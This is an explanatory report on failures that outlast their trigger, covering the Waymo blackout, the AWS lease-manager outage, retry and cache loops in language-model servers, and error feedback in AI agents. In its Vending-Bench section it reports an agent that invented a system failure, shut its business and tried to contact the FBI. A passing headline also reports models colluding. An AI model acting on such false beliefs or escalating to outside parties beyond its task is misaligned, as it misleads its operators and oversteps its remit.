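On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The company acknowledged that slow replies had added to the congestion.

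Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, according to figures from a city hearing in March 2026. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of the company's cars entered that area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was about two stops per car. People had to retrieve just over 60 cars, and in the other 96 percent of stops the car eventually drove on. An emergency dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes that night, and the county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. By the time of the hearing, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

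The backlog clearly amplified the disruption. The disruption would count as persistent if cars kept stalling after the lights came back, but the public evidence does not establish that they did. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., while signals were still dark. Transport Topics (2025) reported that the utility began restoring most of the power by evening, but that 21,000 customers still had none the next day. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) found that complaints about cars blocking traffic continued until just after 10 p.m. and came from places that matched the outage map. This fits a problem that lasted only as long as its cause, although the map does not show when each signal came back. KQED also reported effects into the following day, but these could reflect the time it took to clear up.

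For the jam to sustain itself, congestion would also have to produce further requests or block cars that were otherwise free to leave. Waymo's account includes neither link, only that requests caused delays and delays caused congestion. However, Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from that day showed robotaxis obstructing one another, and speculated that a poor system for managing requests could create spiralling delays. Cars that block each other could stay stuck after the lights return. A Waymo spokesperson, by contrast, blamed some of the slow replies on local connectivity, which would have improved as the network recovered.

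To settle the matter, we would need to know when each signal came back, when requests fell to their usual rate, and when the last stalled car left the junction. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. In a filing published by SFMTA, city agencies told the state regulator that they could not fully determine the effect on emergency response from their own records.

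Waymo ended the disruption by telling its cars to park and then returning them to depots in waves, which removed the source of new requests. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regionwide outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact a remote worker.

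An incident on 4 July 2026 comes closer to a jam that outlasts its cause. Heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars in the city's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. A car with a flat battery stays in the road until it is towed, even after the crowd has gone home, but that alone is lasting damage rather than a sustaining loop. A loop would require dead cars to hold up others until their batteries ran down too, and nobody has shown that this happened.

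### What carries over to AI systems

The drivers on the ring road were following their instructions, and every car worked. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's problem during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in its cars. An AI service could likewise fail while each of its models and servers does what its designers intended, so a search for a broken part would find nothing. The asymmetry between collapse and recovery also applies to AI services.

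In the measured cases, a jam reduces a road's capacity by at most about a fifth, because a stuck driver is still only one driver. An overloaded computer system can lose more, because a program can send the same request many times. Software can also recover faster, since an operator can delete a queue of requests in a moment, whereas somebody has to drive or tow each car away. Human drivers vary, and only some hesitate at any given time, but cars that run the same software can all meet the same difficulty at once. This makes a surge of requests more likely, though a single update can then change how all the cars respond.

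## Overloaded computing services and AI model servers

Engineers used to have many names for outages that continued after their causes were gone, such as retry storm, death spiral and persistent congestion. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues argued that these were all one kind of failure, which they called metastable. Their examples were simplified versions of incidents at Facebook. They admitted that such failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since similar problems are well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

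Bronson and colleagues gave no figures on how often this happens. To find out, Huang and colleagues went through public incident reports, more than 600 of them according to slides by Huang (2022). They found 21 metastable failures and added a case from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Hidden bugs and engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration, accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade were metastable.

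The survey is good evidence that these failures occur in production and can last a long time, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and the reports often leave out what happened inside the system, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgment and marked several cases as only plausible.

Their example of a vulnerable system is a database behind a cache. Suppose the database can answer 300 requests a second. If the cache handles 90 percent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle. This weakness is easy to miss while the cache is working. An AI model server has a similar weakness.

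### Components that are stable alone but not together

Huang and colleagues treat metastable failure as a form of overload, caused by extra work or lost capacity. In 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues objected that this describes only symptoms, and argued that the cause lies in how components interact.

The paper distinguishes a fault from a failure. Each component is stabilising, meaning that it returns to a good state if the rest of the system behaves well. For example, a server works through its queue, and a client resends a request until it gets an answer. The system has a metastable fault if its components form a cycle in which each one's recovery actions can push the next one further from its good state. Formally, the paper assigns each component a number that is zero in its good states and that its own actions never increase. For a server, this could be the number of queued requests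 beyond what it can process in one step. In a faulty cycle, each component can raise the next one's number or keep it from falling.

As in the group's 2025 model, a cycle is necessary but not sufficient. Here the outcome also depends on the order of events. If the helpful actions come first for long enough, the system stabilizes.

The main case is the gaming platform whose number of active servers kept rising and falling. A manager program monitored regular signals, called heartbeats, from each active server. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Then several servers crashed, and the rest had to carry more load. Some became so busy that they missed heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep almost at once but took longer to wake, so the remaining ones became even busier and missed heartbeats too. By the time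 the replacements woke, too few servers were active, and the replacements also became overloaded. The cycle continued after the crashed servers had recovered.

To fix this, a redesigned manager delays each sleep command until the replacement servers have had time to wake. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the number of active servers then returns to its minimum if the crashes stop and overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The proof covers a simplified model rather than the platform's own software.

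This case only partly supports their objection. Overload was still half of the loop, since busy servers missed their heartbeats, and a sleeping server can count as lost capacity. But there was no flood of requests, and the repair did not require turning users away.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, two copies of an AWS program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list. This erased the northern Virginia address of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend.

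One of those services was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. An internal program manages EC2's physical machines and holds a lease on each one, a temporary record that the program is in charge of that machine. To keep a lease, the program must check in every few minutes. These checks need the database, so they failed and leases began to expire. Customers' existing servers kept running, but a machine without a lease could not start new virtual servers.

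| Pacific time | What happened | What still held up new servers |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's address disappeared | The original fault |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the address | Lease work that kept timing out |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the managers | Leases not yet restored |
| 5:28 a.m. | Every machine had a lease again | A backlog of network updates, and limits on requests |
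| 10:36 a.m. | Network updates reached normal speed | Limits on requests |
| 1:50 p.m. | Engineers had removed the limits | Nothing |

Once the database was back, the managers tried to renew the leases of a very large number of machines at once. Each renewal took so long that it timed out before it finished, and the system queued another attempt. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and reports that the managers could make no progress. The engineers had no established recovery procedure, so they proceeded carefully and tried several measures before restarting the managers. The restarts cleared the queues, which made each renewal fast enough to finish in time.

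This was very probably a self-sustaining failure. The managers were still stuck after the database had been healthy for an hour and 49 minutes, because of the timeouts and repeated attempts. The evidence is imperfect because the engineers reduced incoming work at the same time as they cleared the queues. AWS's summary also gives no queue lengths, so outsiders can't calculate how long the backlog alone should have taken to clear.

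For the rest of the morning, new servers started but could not connect properly, because each one needs a network configuration and many of these updates had piled up while the managers were stuck. AWS describes this as a backlog that another program worked through while engineers reduced that program's load, with no sign that the delay created new updates. In the last few hours, engineers lifted their limits gradually as a precaution. The self-sustaining phase therefore accounts for at most about three of the 11 hours and 25 minutes between the database repair and full recovery.

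A second loop may have formed during the backlog. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began using new servers before their network configuration had arrived. Health checks on them alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays caused the system to remove more capacity. Engineers stopped the loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal. The loop resembles the gaming platform's oscillation, but the network delays that triggered it lasted until 10:36, so it is unclear whether the loop would have continued after they ended.

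AWS has since promised tests of how the lease managers recover, and limits on incoming work that depend on how long the queue is.

### How a server runs a language model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model server handles a request in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. The second, called decode, produces the remaining tokens one at a time. During prefill, the server computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt and keeps them in memory because decode needs them at each step.

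The server can also keep these results after it finishes the answer. If a later prompt begins with the same text, known as a shared prefix, the server reuses the stored results and runs prefill only on the new part. When memory fills up, the server discards the least recently used results.

Cache reuse matters most for AI agents, which alternate between calling a model and using tools such as a command line. With each call, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the median prompt in coding tasks had about 25,600 tokens, 98 percent of which had already appeared in the previous call. A working cache can reduce a server's prefill work by a factor of up to 50.

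Two experiments from November 2026 show how such a server can stay in a failed state. In one, clients sustain the feedback loop by resending calls that have timed out. In the other, clients don't retry, and the loop involves the cache.

### Retries that keep a model server busy

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one graphics processor with vLLM, a program for serving models. They first measured its capacity at 2.78 calls a second for prompts of about 12,000 tokens. Their simulated clients timed out after 120 seconds and resent the call up to three times, waiting at most three seconds before each retry.

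Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for the next 107 seconds, and then at 0.6 times capacity again for 12 minutes. During the surge, the excess load was 1.7 times capacity, which left a backlog of 1.7 × 107, or about 182 seconds of work at full speed. Afterwards, 0.4 of the capacity was free, so the backlog should have taken 182/0.4, or 455 seconds, to clear.

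Without retries, service recovered slowly, 480 to 540 seconds after the surge, close to the prediction. With retries, no call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge ever got an answer.

Each call led to four attempts, so a demand of 0.6 times capacity became 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity. The measured figure was between 2.33 and 2.47. The server completed attempts at 95 to 98 percent of its capacity throughout, but every answer to a call from this period came after the client had stopped waiting. Recovery is certain only when demand is below a quarter of capacity, as at the help desk with an amplification factor of four.

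The size of the surge determined whether this loop took hold. Zhang and Wang repeated the test with smaller surges and two more models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Calls during the surge | Backlog left behind | Outcome with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times capacity | 54 seconds | All three models recovered |
| 2 times capacity | 107 seconds | Two recovered, one did not |
| 2.7 times capacity | 182 seconds | None recovered |

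Clients wait 120 seconds for a response, so most calls still succeeded on the first attempt after the smallest surge. After the largest, new calls timed out before the server reached them. Once the surge had passed, demand and retry rules were the same in every case and only the history differed, which is consistent with a bistable system. However, the comparison uses only one run for each combination, and Zhang and Wang do not derive an exact boundary from it.

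### Why cancelling abandoned calls was not enough

Zhang and Wang tried notifying the server when a client left, so that it would stop working on calls nobody was waiting for. vLLM then dropped each abandoned call within half a second. When clients did not retry, this cut the recovery time to 360 seconds. With retries, the server did not recover. It answered only 13 to 15 percent of the calls that arrived after the surge, mostly once the 12 minutes were over and new calls had stopped. The other two models answered 28 to 38 percent, but they did not recover either.

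The problem was that the server took the oldest attempt first. The queue had grown to about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so when the server started on a retry, the client was typically less than half a second from giving up. The server began to process the prompt, then dropped the work when the client left, and the client sent a new attempt to the back of the queue.

Attempts that the server later dropped took up 79 to 85 percent of its prompt processing. The server could not stop some of that work because it sends the work to the graphics processor in large batches, and each batch runs to the end. Smaller batches raised the share of answered calls to between 21 and 24 percent but did not restore service. The next attempt could reuse stored results only for the 2,000-token opening that all the prompts shared, so it could not build on the abandoned one.

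The causal account of Farahbakhsh and colleagues fits this well. Resending a lost call and dropping a call that nobody wants are each sensible, but together they caused the server to start many calls and finish very few.

### What restored service

Zhang and Wang tested several remedies in a proxy, a program that sits between the clients and the server. One was a retry budget, under which the proxy refused any retry that would take retries above 10 percent of first attempts in the past minute. With first attempts at 0.6 of capacity, total demand could then be at most 0.66 of capacity, and the server recovered. But only about half of the calls made during the surge ever got an answer, no more than with no remedy.

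Another was coalescing, which joins a retry to the attempt already in progress, so four attempts give the server no more work than one. Every call got an answer, although nearly half of the answers to calls from the surge came after the first 120 seconds.

| Remedy, with retries on | Did service recover? | Surge calls that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
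| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |
| Limit of 100 calls in the server | Yes | 41% |
| Limit of 100 in the server, newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |

Coalescing failed when Zhang and Wang combined it with immediate cancellation. The server had dropped the earlier attempt by the time a retry arrived, so the retry had nothing to join and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem because clients always retried within three seconds.

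The choice between a budget and coalescing depends on whether a late answer is still useful. With cancellation on, the budget delivered more than 99 percent of later calls on time, compared with about 89 percent for coalescing with delayed cancellation. That form of coalescing eventually answered every call, which may matter more to an agent that cannot finish its task without a reply. Coalescing is also harder to set up, because every retry must carry the same label as the original call and reach the same proxy. The OpenAI library that Zhang and Wang tested did not add such a label by default.

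A limit on the queue works if it keeps the wait shorter than the clients' timeout, which was 120 seconds. At about 2.8 calls a second, a server with 100 calls in it needs 36 seconds to clear them. Zhang and Wang also tried a limit of 338 calls, which makes the wait almost exactly 120 seconds, and the server recovered in only half of the runs. A limit of 100 in the server did not help when the proxy held the remaining calls in its own queue and served the oldest first, because the total wait was still too long.

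In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated web server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Its clients timed out after five seconds and retried up to five times. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still failing 30 minutes after a surge. A full queue of that size meant a 15-second wait, three times the clients' timeout. The server recovered when the queue could hold only 35 requests, which limited the wait to 3.5 seconds.

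### Agent sessions that crowd out the cache

Lu and colleagues found a loop that needs no retries. They replayed 216 recorded coding sessions on SGLang, another program for serving models. It ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with one graphics processor for prefill and one for decode. New sessions began at an average of 3.3 a minute, and the server handled them easily. The first token of an answer arrived after about 0.2 seconds.

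After the arrival rate rose by 33 percent for ten minutes, the server recovered within 20 minutes. After the rate doubled for the same time, the server's performance kept getting worse even after arrivals returned to 3.3 a minute. The typical wait for a first token reached about a minute. Of the sessions that arrived in the hour after this surge, the server completed 17 at an acceptable speed, compared with 138 in a run with no surge.

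Those figures count only sessions that took at most four times as long as they would on an idle server and whose answers arrived at a steady pace. The server still completed 80 percent as many individual calls as in the run without a surge. A user would still have gotten replies, but the agent would have been several times slower.

The loop begins with slow calls. A session ends only after its last call, so when each call takes longer, sessions stay open longer, and the number of open sessions rises as new ones arrive. Each session has a long conversation, which the server keeps in its cache if there is room. When these conversations together reach about twice the size of the cache, the server often discards one just before its agent makes the next call. The share of prompt text that the server can reuse then drops, in this case from 95 to 27 percent. It has to process the rest again, which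 makes every call even slower.

SGLang adds to the delay by reserving decode memory for an answer before prefill starts, so calls still waiting for prefill hold memory that other calls could use. After the larger surge, waiting calls held two thirds of this memory, and half as many calls were producing answers as in the run without a surge.

To find out what kept the failure going, Lu and colleagues ran another test with a ten-minute burst of short sessions at four times the normal rate. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, the researchers ended those 65 at once, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the 65 finish, which took up to 25 minutes, but even then the server did not recover. Ordinary sessions kept piling up until 2.4 times as many were open as in a run without a burst.

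This is the strongest evidence in either experiment that the failure sustained itself. New sessions arrived at the same times in both runs, and the only difference was the stored state. In the second run, the number of open sessions kept rising after the extra sessions had gone, which rules out a backlog that was merely slow to clear. However, the researchers intervened as soon as the burst ended, so the test does not show whether ending some sessions would rescue a server that had been failing for an hour. In practice, ending a session would also leave somebody's task unfinished.

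Later rescues have been tested only in simulations. Lu and colleagues simulated a larger set-up with one processor for prefill and three for decode, normally running at half its overload level, the load that would overload it without a surge. After ten minutes at four times the normal arrival rate, it recovered if arrivals fell to 0.1 of the overload level, but stayed in its failed state at 0.2. With extra cache in ordinary memory, it recovered at 0.2 but not at 0.5. The cache's contents are part of the problem. After a collapse, the simulated server could reuse only 26 to 37 percent of stored text, compared with 81 to 93 percent for a healthy server at the same level of demand. It has to recompute the lost results before it can reuse them, and it has little spare capacity to do this.

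The group's remedy, Basin, limits how many sessions can be active at once, decides which go first, borrows idle decode memory for the cache, and turns away excess sessions if demand stays too high. When the researchers switched it on in a simulated server that had already failed, it cleared the backlog in 103 to 128 minutes. On real hardware, they started an early version before the surge. It completed 2.35 to 3.59 times as many sessions at an acceptable speed as a server that relied on extra cache alone. The cache-only server stayed in its failed state in all four tests.

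Servers do not have this weakness if decode reaches its limit before the cache does, because losing the cache is not what holds them back. Decode reached its limit first in 19 of the 36 set-ups that Lu and colleagues simulated. Adding cache lets a server recover from a higher load, while adding processors for decode makes the cache more likely to fail first.

### Why the usual measurements gave little warning

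Before the surge in Lu and colleagues' test, the prefill processor was running at about a twelfth of its capacity, queues were short, and there was spare memory. Doubling the traffic for ten minutes was enough to break the server, although an operator would have concluded from its earlier state that it could take far more traffic than it was receiving.

The reading was accurate, but it depended on the cache. While reuse worked, the server had to process about 2,500 new tokens a second. When reuse failed, the same kind of traffic required 28,000 to 35,000, and the processor could handle only about 31,000. Memory use was also misleading, because it counted calls in progress but not agents busy with a tool, whose conversations the server would soon need again. Comparing the total length of all open conversations with the size of the cache would have been more useful.

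Measurements can also be misleading during a failure. vLLM counts a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears. Zhang and Wang found that, with retries and cancellation on, this counter missed between a third and a half of all prompt processing because the server dropped so many calls before the first token. Software that adds servers based on this counter would have greatly underestimated the server's work.

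### From test benches to real services

In the Amazon outage, a large production system stayed in a failed state after the trigger was gone, but the part that stayed failed was not a model server. In the two experiments, real model-serving software did the same under artificial traffic. There is not yet any public evidence of a commercial model service staying down in this way, with measurements of what kept it down. Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage among recent metastable failures, but an outage at an AI company does not necessarily start in the servers that run its models.

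Some of the conditions for this kind of failure exist in production. Zhang and Wang cite a study of commercial model services in which the front end reported a timeout for calls that the back-end server later finished. They also report that Amazon's model service, Bedrock, stops accepting requests when a queue stays too long for a while, partly to prevent a flood of retries.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an accidental case. Pandey and Singh were running 100 test agents when their model provider returned a brief error. All the agents retried at the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The retries clearly made a short fault worse, but Pandey and Singh, who work for a company in this business, do not show that the failure would have continued for new requests.

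Real traffic surges may often be too small to cause a lasting failure. In traffic records from Alibaba, which Lu and colleagues scaled down to the size of a single deployment, the busiest ten minutes were 16 to 49 percent above the hourly average. The server in their main test recovered from a 33 percent rise. In their simulations, rises of 25 to 50 percent caused a lasting failure only when the server was already close to its limit. A fault that removes part of a service's capacity could have a larger effect, but neither the main test nor the simulations included one.

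It is also unclear how real clients would behave. Zhang and Wang's clients all waited 120 seconds for a complete answer. OpenAI's software library waits up to 600 seconds for the next piece of an answer and retries twice by default. Two retries would still raise demand from 0.6 to 1.8 times capacity, but a client that waits 600 seconds starts to retry only when the backlog is about that long. People also give up or switch to another service, which reduces the demand a loop would need to continue.

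Commercial services spread calls over many servers and add more when demand rises. This could stop a loop early or move the excess load from one failing server to the next. Zhang and Wang used a single server, and Lu and colleagues examined larger groups of servers only in simulation. To settle the question, a provider would have to publish what happened after a real surge, including how many calls were new and how many were retries, how much stored text its servers could reuse, and what its engineers changed before service returned.

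## AI agents that react to their own and each other's output

An AI agent rereads its own past work because each call to a model includes the conversation so far, known as the context. The context is a stored state that can carry mistakes forward. When several agents read one another's messages, the group's current opinions can also carry mistakes forward.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Long tasks are hard even without a feedback loop. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier mistakes, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 95 percent after about 14. A feedback loop exists only if one mistake makes the next more likely.

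*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a loop with a deliberately simple task. The model was given a dictionary that paired 100 common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it received one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the result. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so one wrong total did not make every later turn wrong. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

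The decline could come from the errors in the context or from its length. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length explains part of the decline. Three very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors rose.

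The paper calls this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

This experiment comes close to the last step of the test for a lasting failure, because it changes only the stored state and keeps the task and the number of turns the same. It shows that the record of past errors does harm, but it does not show that the harm sustains itself, because the researchers set the error rate in the history instead of letting it develop.

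Suppose an agent makes errors on 2 percent of turns after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the history raises that rate by half a point. The error rate eventually settles at 4 percent (2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4), twice what it would be without the feedback, whether the history starts out clean or bad. The agent could have two stable error rates only if, over some range, each extra point of past errors added more than one point of new errors. Even with only one stable rate, an agent with a bad history could take a long time to recover, because after 100 turns a single correct answer barely changes the overall share of errors.

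### Correcting, forgetting and reasoning

Sinha and colleagues also tried to break the loop without supplying the correct answers, by telling models to recheck their previous total before each new step. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

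Removing old turns worked better. The fewer recent turns a Gemma 3 model was given, the longer it stayed accurate. This is a partial reset, and it suits the task because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. An agent halfway through writing a program would lose information it still needs.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. This may be because their training rewards success at the task rather than a plausible continuation, or because the software removes earlier reasoning from the context. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

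To see whether self-conditioning matters outside this task, the researchers read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20 percent of cases on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33 percent on WebShop (simulated online shopping), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are weak evidence because the researchers were looking for the pattern and did not rerun the tasks with a corrected history.

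### Conversations that begin with a wrong guess

A mistake can also begin with missing information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, and cut each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay needs 60 snowballs, can make 20 an hour and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. The models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on that answer after the user supplied the real details.

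Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39 percent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95 percent of their performance, so splitting the instruction did not by itself explain the drop. Most of the loss came from inconsistency: a model's best attempts at an instruction were only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

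The researchers then tested whether repeating the information would repair the damage. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
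| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces restated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

When the user restates everything at the end, the model has all the facts in one message, so the original cause of the failure is gone. But restating the facts recovered only about half of the loss. The models did much better when they got the same facts in a new conversation, so Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new chat.

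This is good evidence that a fresh start works better than a correction, but it does not show that the failure sustains itself. The test covers only one reply after the correction, and the corrected conversation might have caught up with the fresh one after a few more turns. The old conversation was also longer, which can reduce accuracy by itself.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much here as the other models, whereas reasoning protected Qwen3 in the adding task. The kind of mistake probably matters, because a wrong guess about what the user wants can look like one of the user's requirements, while a wrong sum doesn't affect the next number in the dictionary. Laban and colleagues found that the reasoning models' answers were about a third longer than the other models', and that longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

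Work from 2026 suggests that training or better handling of the conversation can reduce the drop in performance over several turns. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misread what users intend, and reports a method that substantially reduces the drop. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) notes that even leading models still do worse over several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small open models to give the same answers in a conversation as they give when they see the full instruction. The models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

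### A vending business that goes off course

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and had to keep the machine stocked by ordering goods by email. It could read the latest 30,000 tokens of its own history and save notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But in at least one of those runs the model sold nothing, and every model tested had runs that went off course and rarely recovered.

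In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent could not stock the machine because its orders had not yet arrived, although it assumed they had. Goods in the simulation arrive a few days after a successful order, so waiting should have solved the problem. Instead, the agent looked for a nonexistent support team, announced that the business was closing, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

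An early mistake eventually drops out of a 30,000-token window unless the agent keeps repeating it in new messages or notes. This repetition could form a sustaining loop. The agent's emails are consistent with that explanation, since each treated the supposed system failure as fact. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the window filled up, so the agents were probably not failing just because they had run out of memory.

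However, they did not try clearing the context of an agent that had gone off course while leaving its business unchanged. Other runs with the same model went well, but those runs also began with a new business, so they don't show whether resetting only the agent would have worked.

Newer models do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the test that lasts a full simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers. In a competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In the 2025 tests, Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average. The new results suggest that breakdowns have become less common or less costly, but an average balance does not show how many runs broke down or whether any recovered.

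### Groups that hold a majority in place

With several agents, the loop can run through the group instead of through one agent's context. De Marzo and colleagues studied a simple case with groups of 50 agents, all running the same model, and gave each agent one of two opinions. One agent at a time then saw a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and chose which of the two to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous choice, and the researchers changed the names and order on the list each time. They repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

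For each model and pair of opinions, they measured how often an agent chose the first opinion as the share of the group supporting it varied. They then fitted the copying model's S-shaped curve to these results to get a copying strength and a bias for each combination. With a bias of 0.2 towards the first opinion, for example, an agent is equally likely to choose either one when 60 percent of the group supports the second.

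These numbers can be used to predict whether a majority that goes against the model's bias can last. The predicted share of pairs where it can was more than 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. To check the predictions, the researchers picked 20 pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95 percent of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs where the majority lasted from those where it dissolved.

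De Marzo and colleagues call these majorities misaligned, meaning only that the group supports the opinion it would not have reached from an even split. A majority for pasta would count if the model preferred pizza. The percentages therefore measure how often groups can get stuck, not how often they cause harm.

The result also depends on the model and the question. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, groups that began evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 90 percent of a group began with biological sex classification, nearly all groups stayed with it. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups running the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting point. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question.

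### Adding agents and taking them away

To look for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their opinion. They began with 30 fixed supporters of the second opinion alongside 50 ordinary agents. They reduced the 30 step by step to zero, added fixed supporters of the first opinion until there were 30, and then reversed the process. Each step began with the opinions the ordinary agents held at the end of the previous one. The group switched opinions at different points in the two directions, so with the same fixed agents it could hold either opinion, depending on what had come before.

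In this experiment, the researchers waited only 50 updates after each change before they began measuring. If one agent reconsiders per update, as in their other simulations, each agent had reconsidered only about once. In that case, a group that was just slow to respond could also produce a loop, or a real loop could look wider than it is. However, the switching points across all models were close to those calculated from copying strength and bias, so slowness is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

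A simpler experiment gives better evidence. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 fixed agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group changed its opinion and did not change back. Another group, choosing between renewable and non-renewable energy, returned to its earlier opinion even after 225 fixed agents had been added and removed. The first group is a clear simulated case of a failure that outlasts its trigger, because its original agents and the question were the same before the fixed agents were added and after they were removed.

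The abstract says that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause such shifts, but the 35 used here, alongside 50 others, were not a small number. They made up 41 percent of the total. Judging by the sweep, 30 or fewer would probably have been enough for this question, though 30 would still be a large minority. The paper also reports that less than 10 percent is enough for some pairs.

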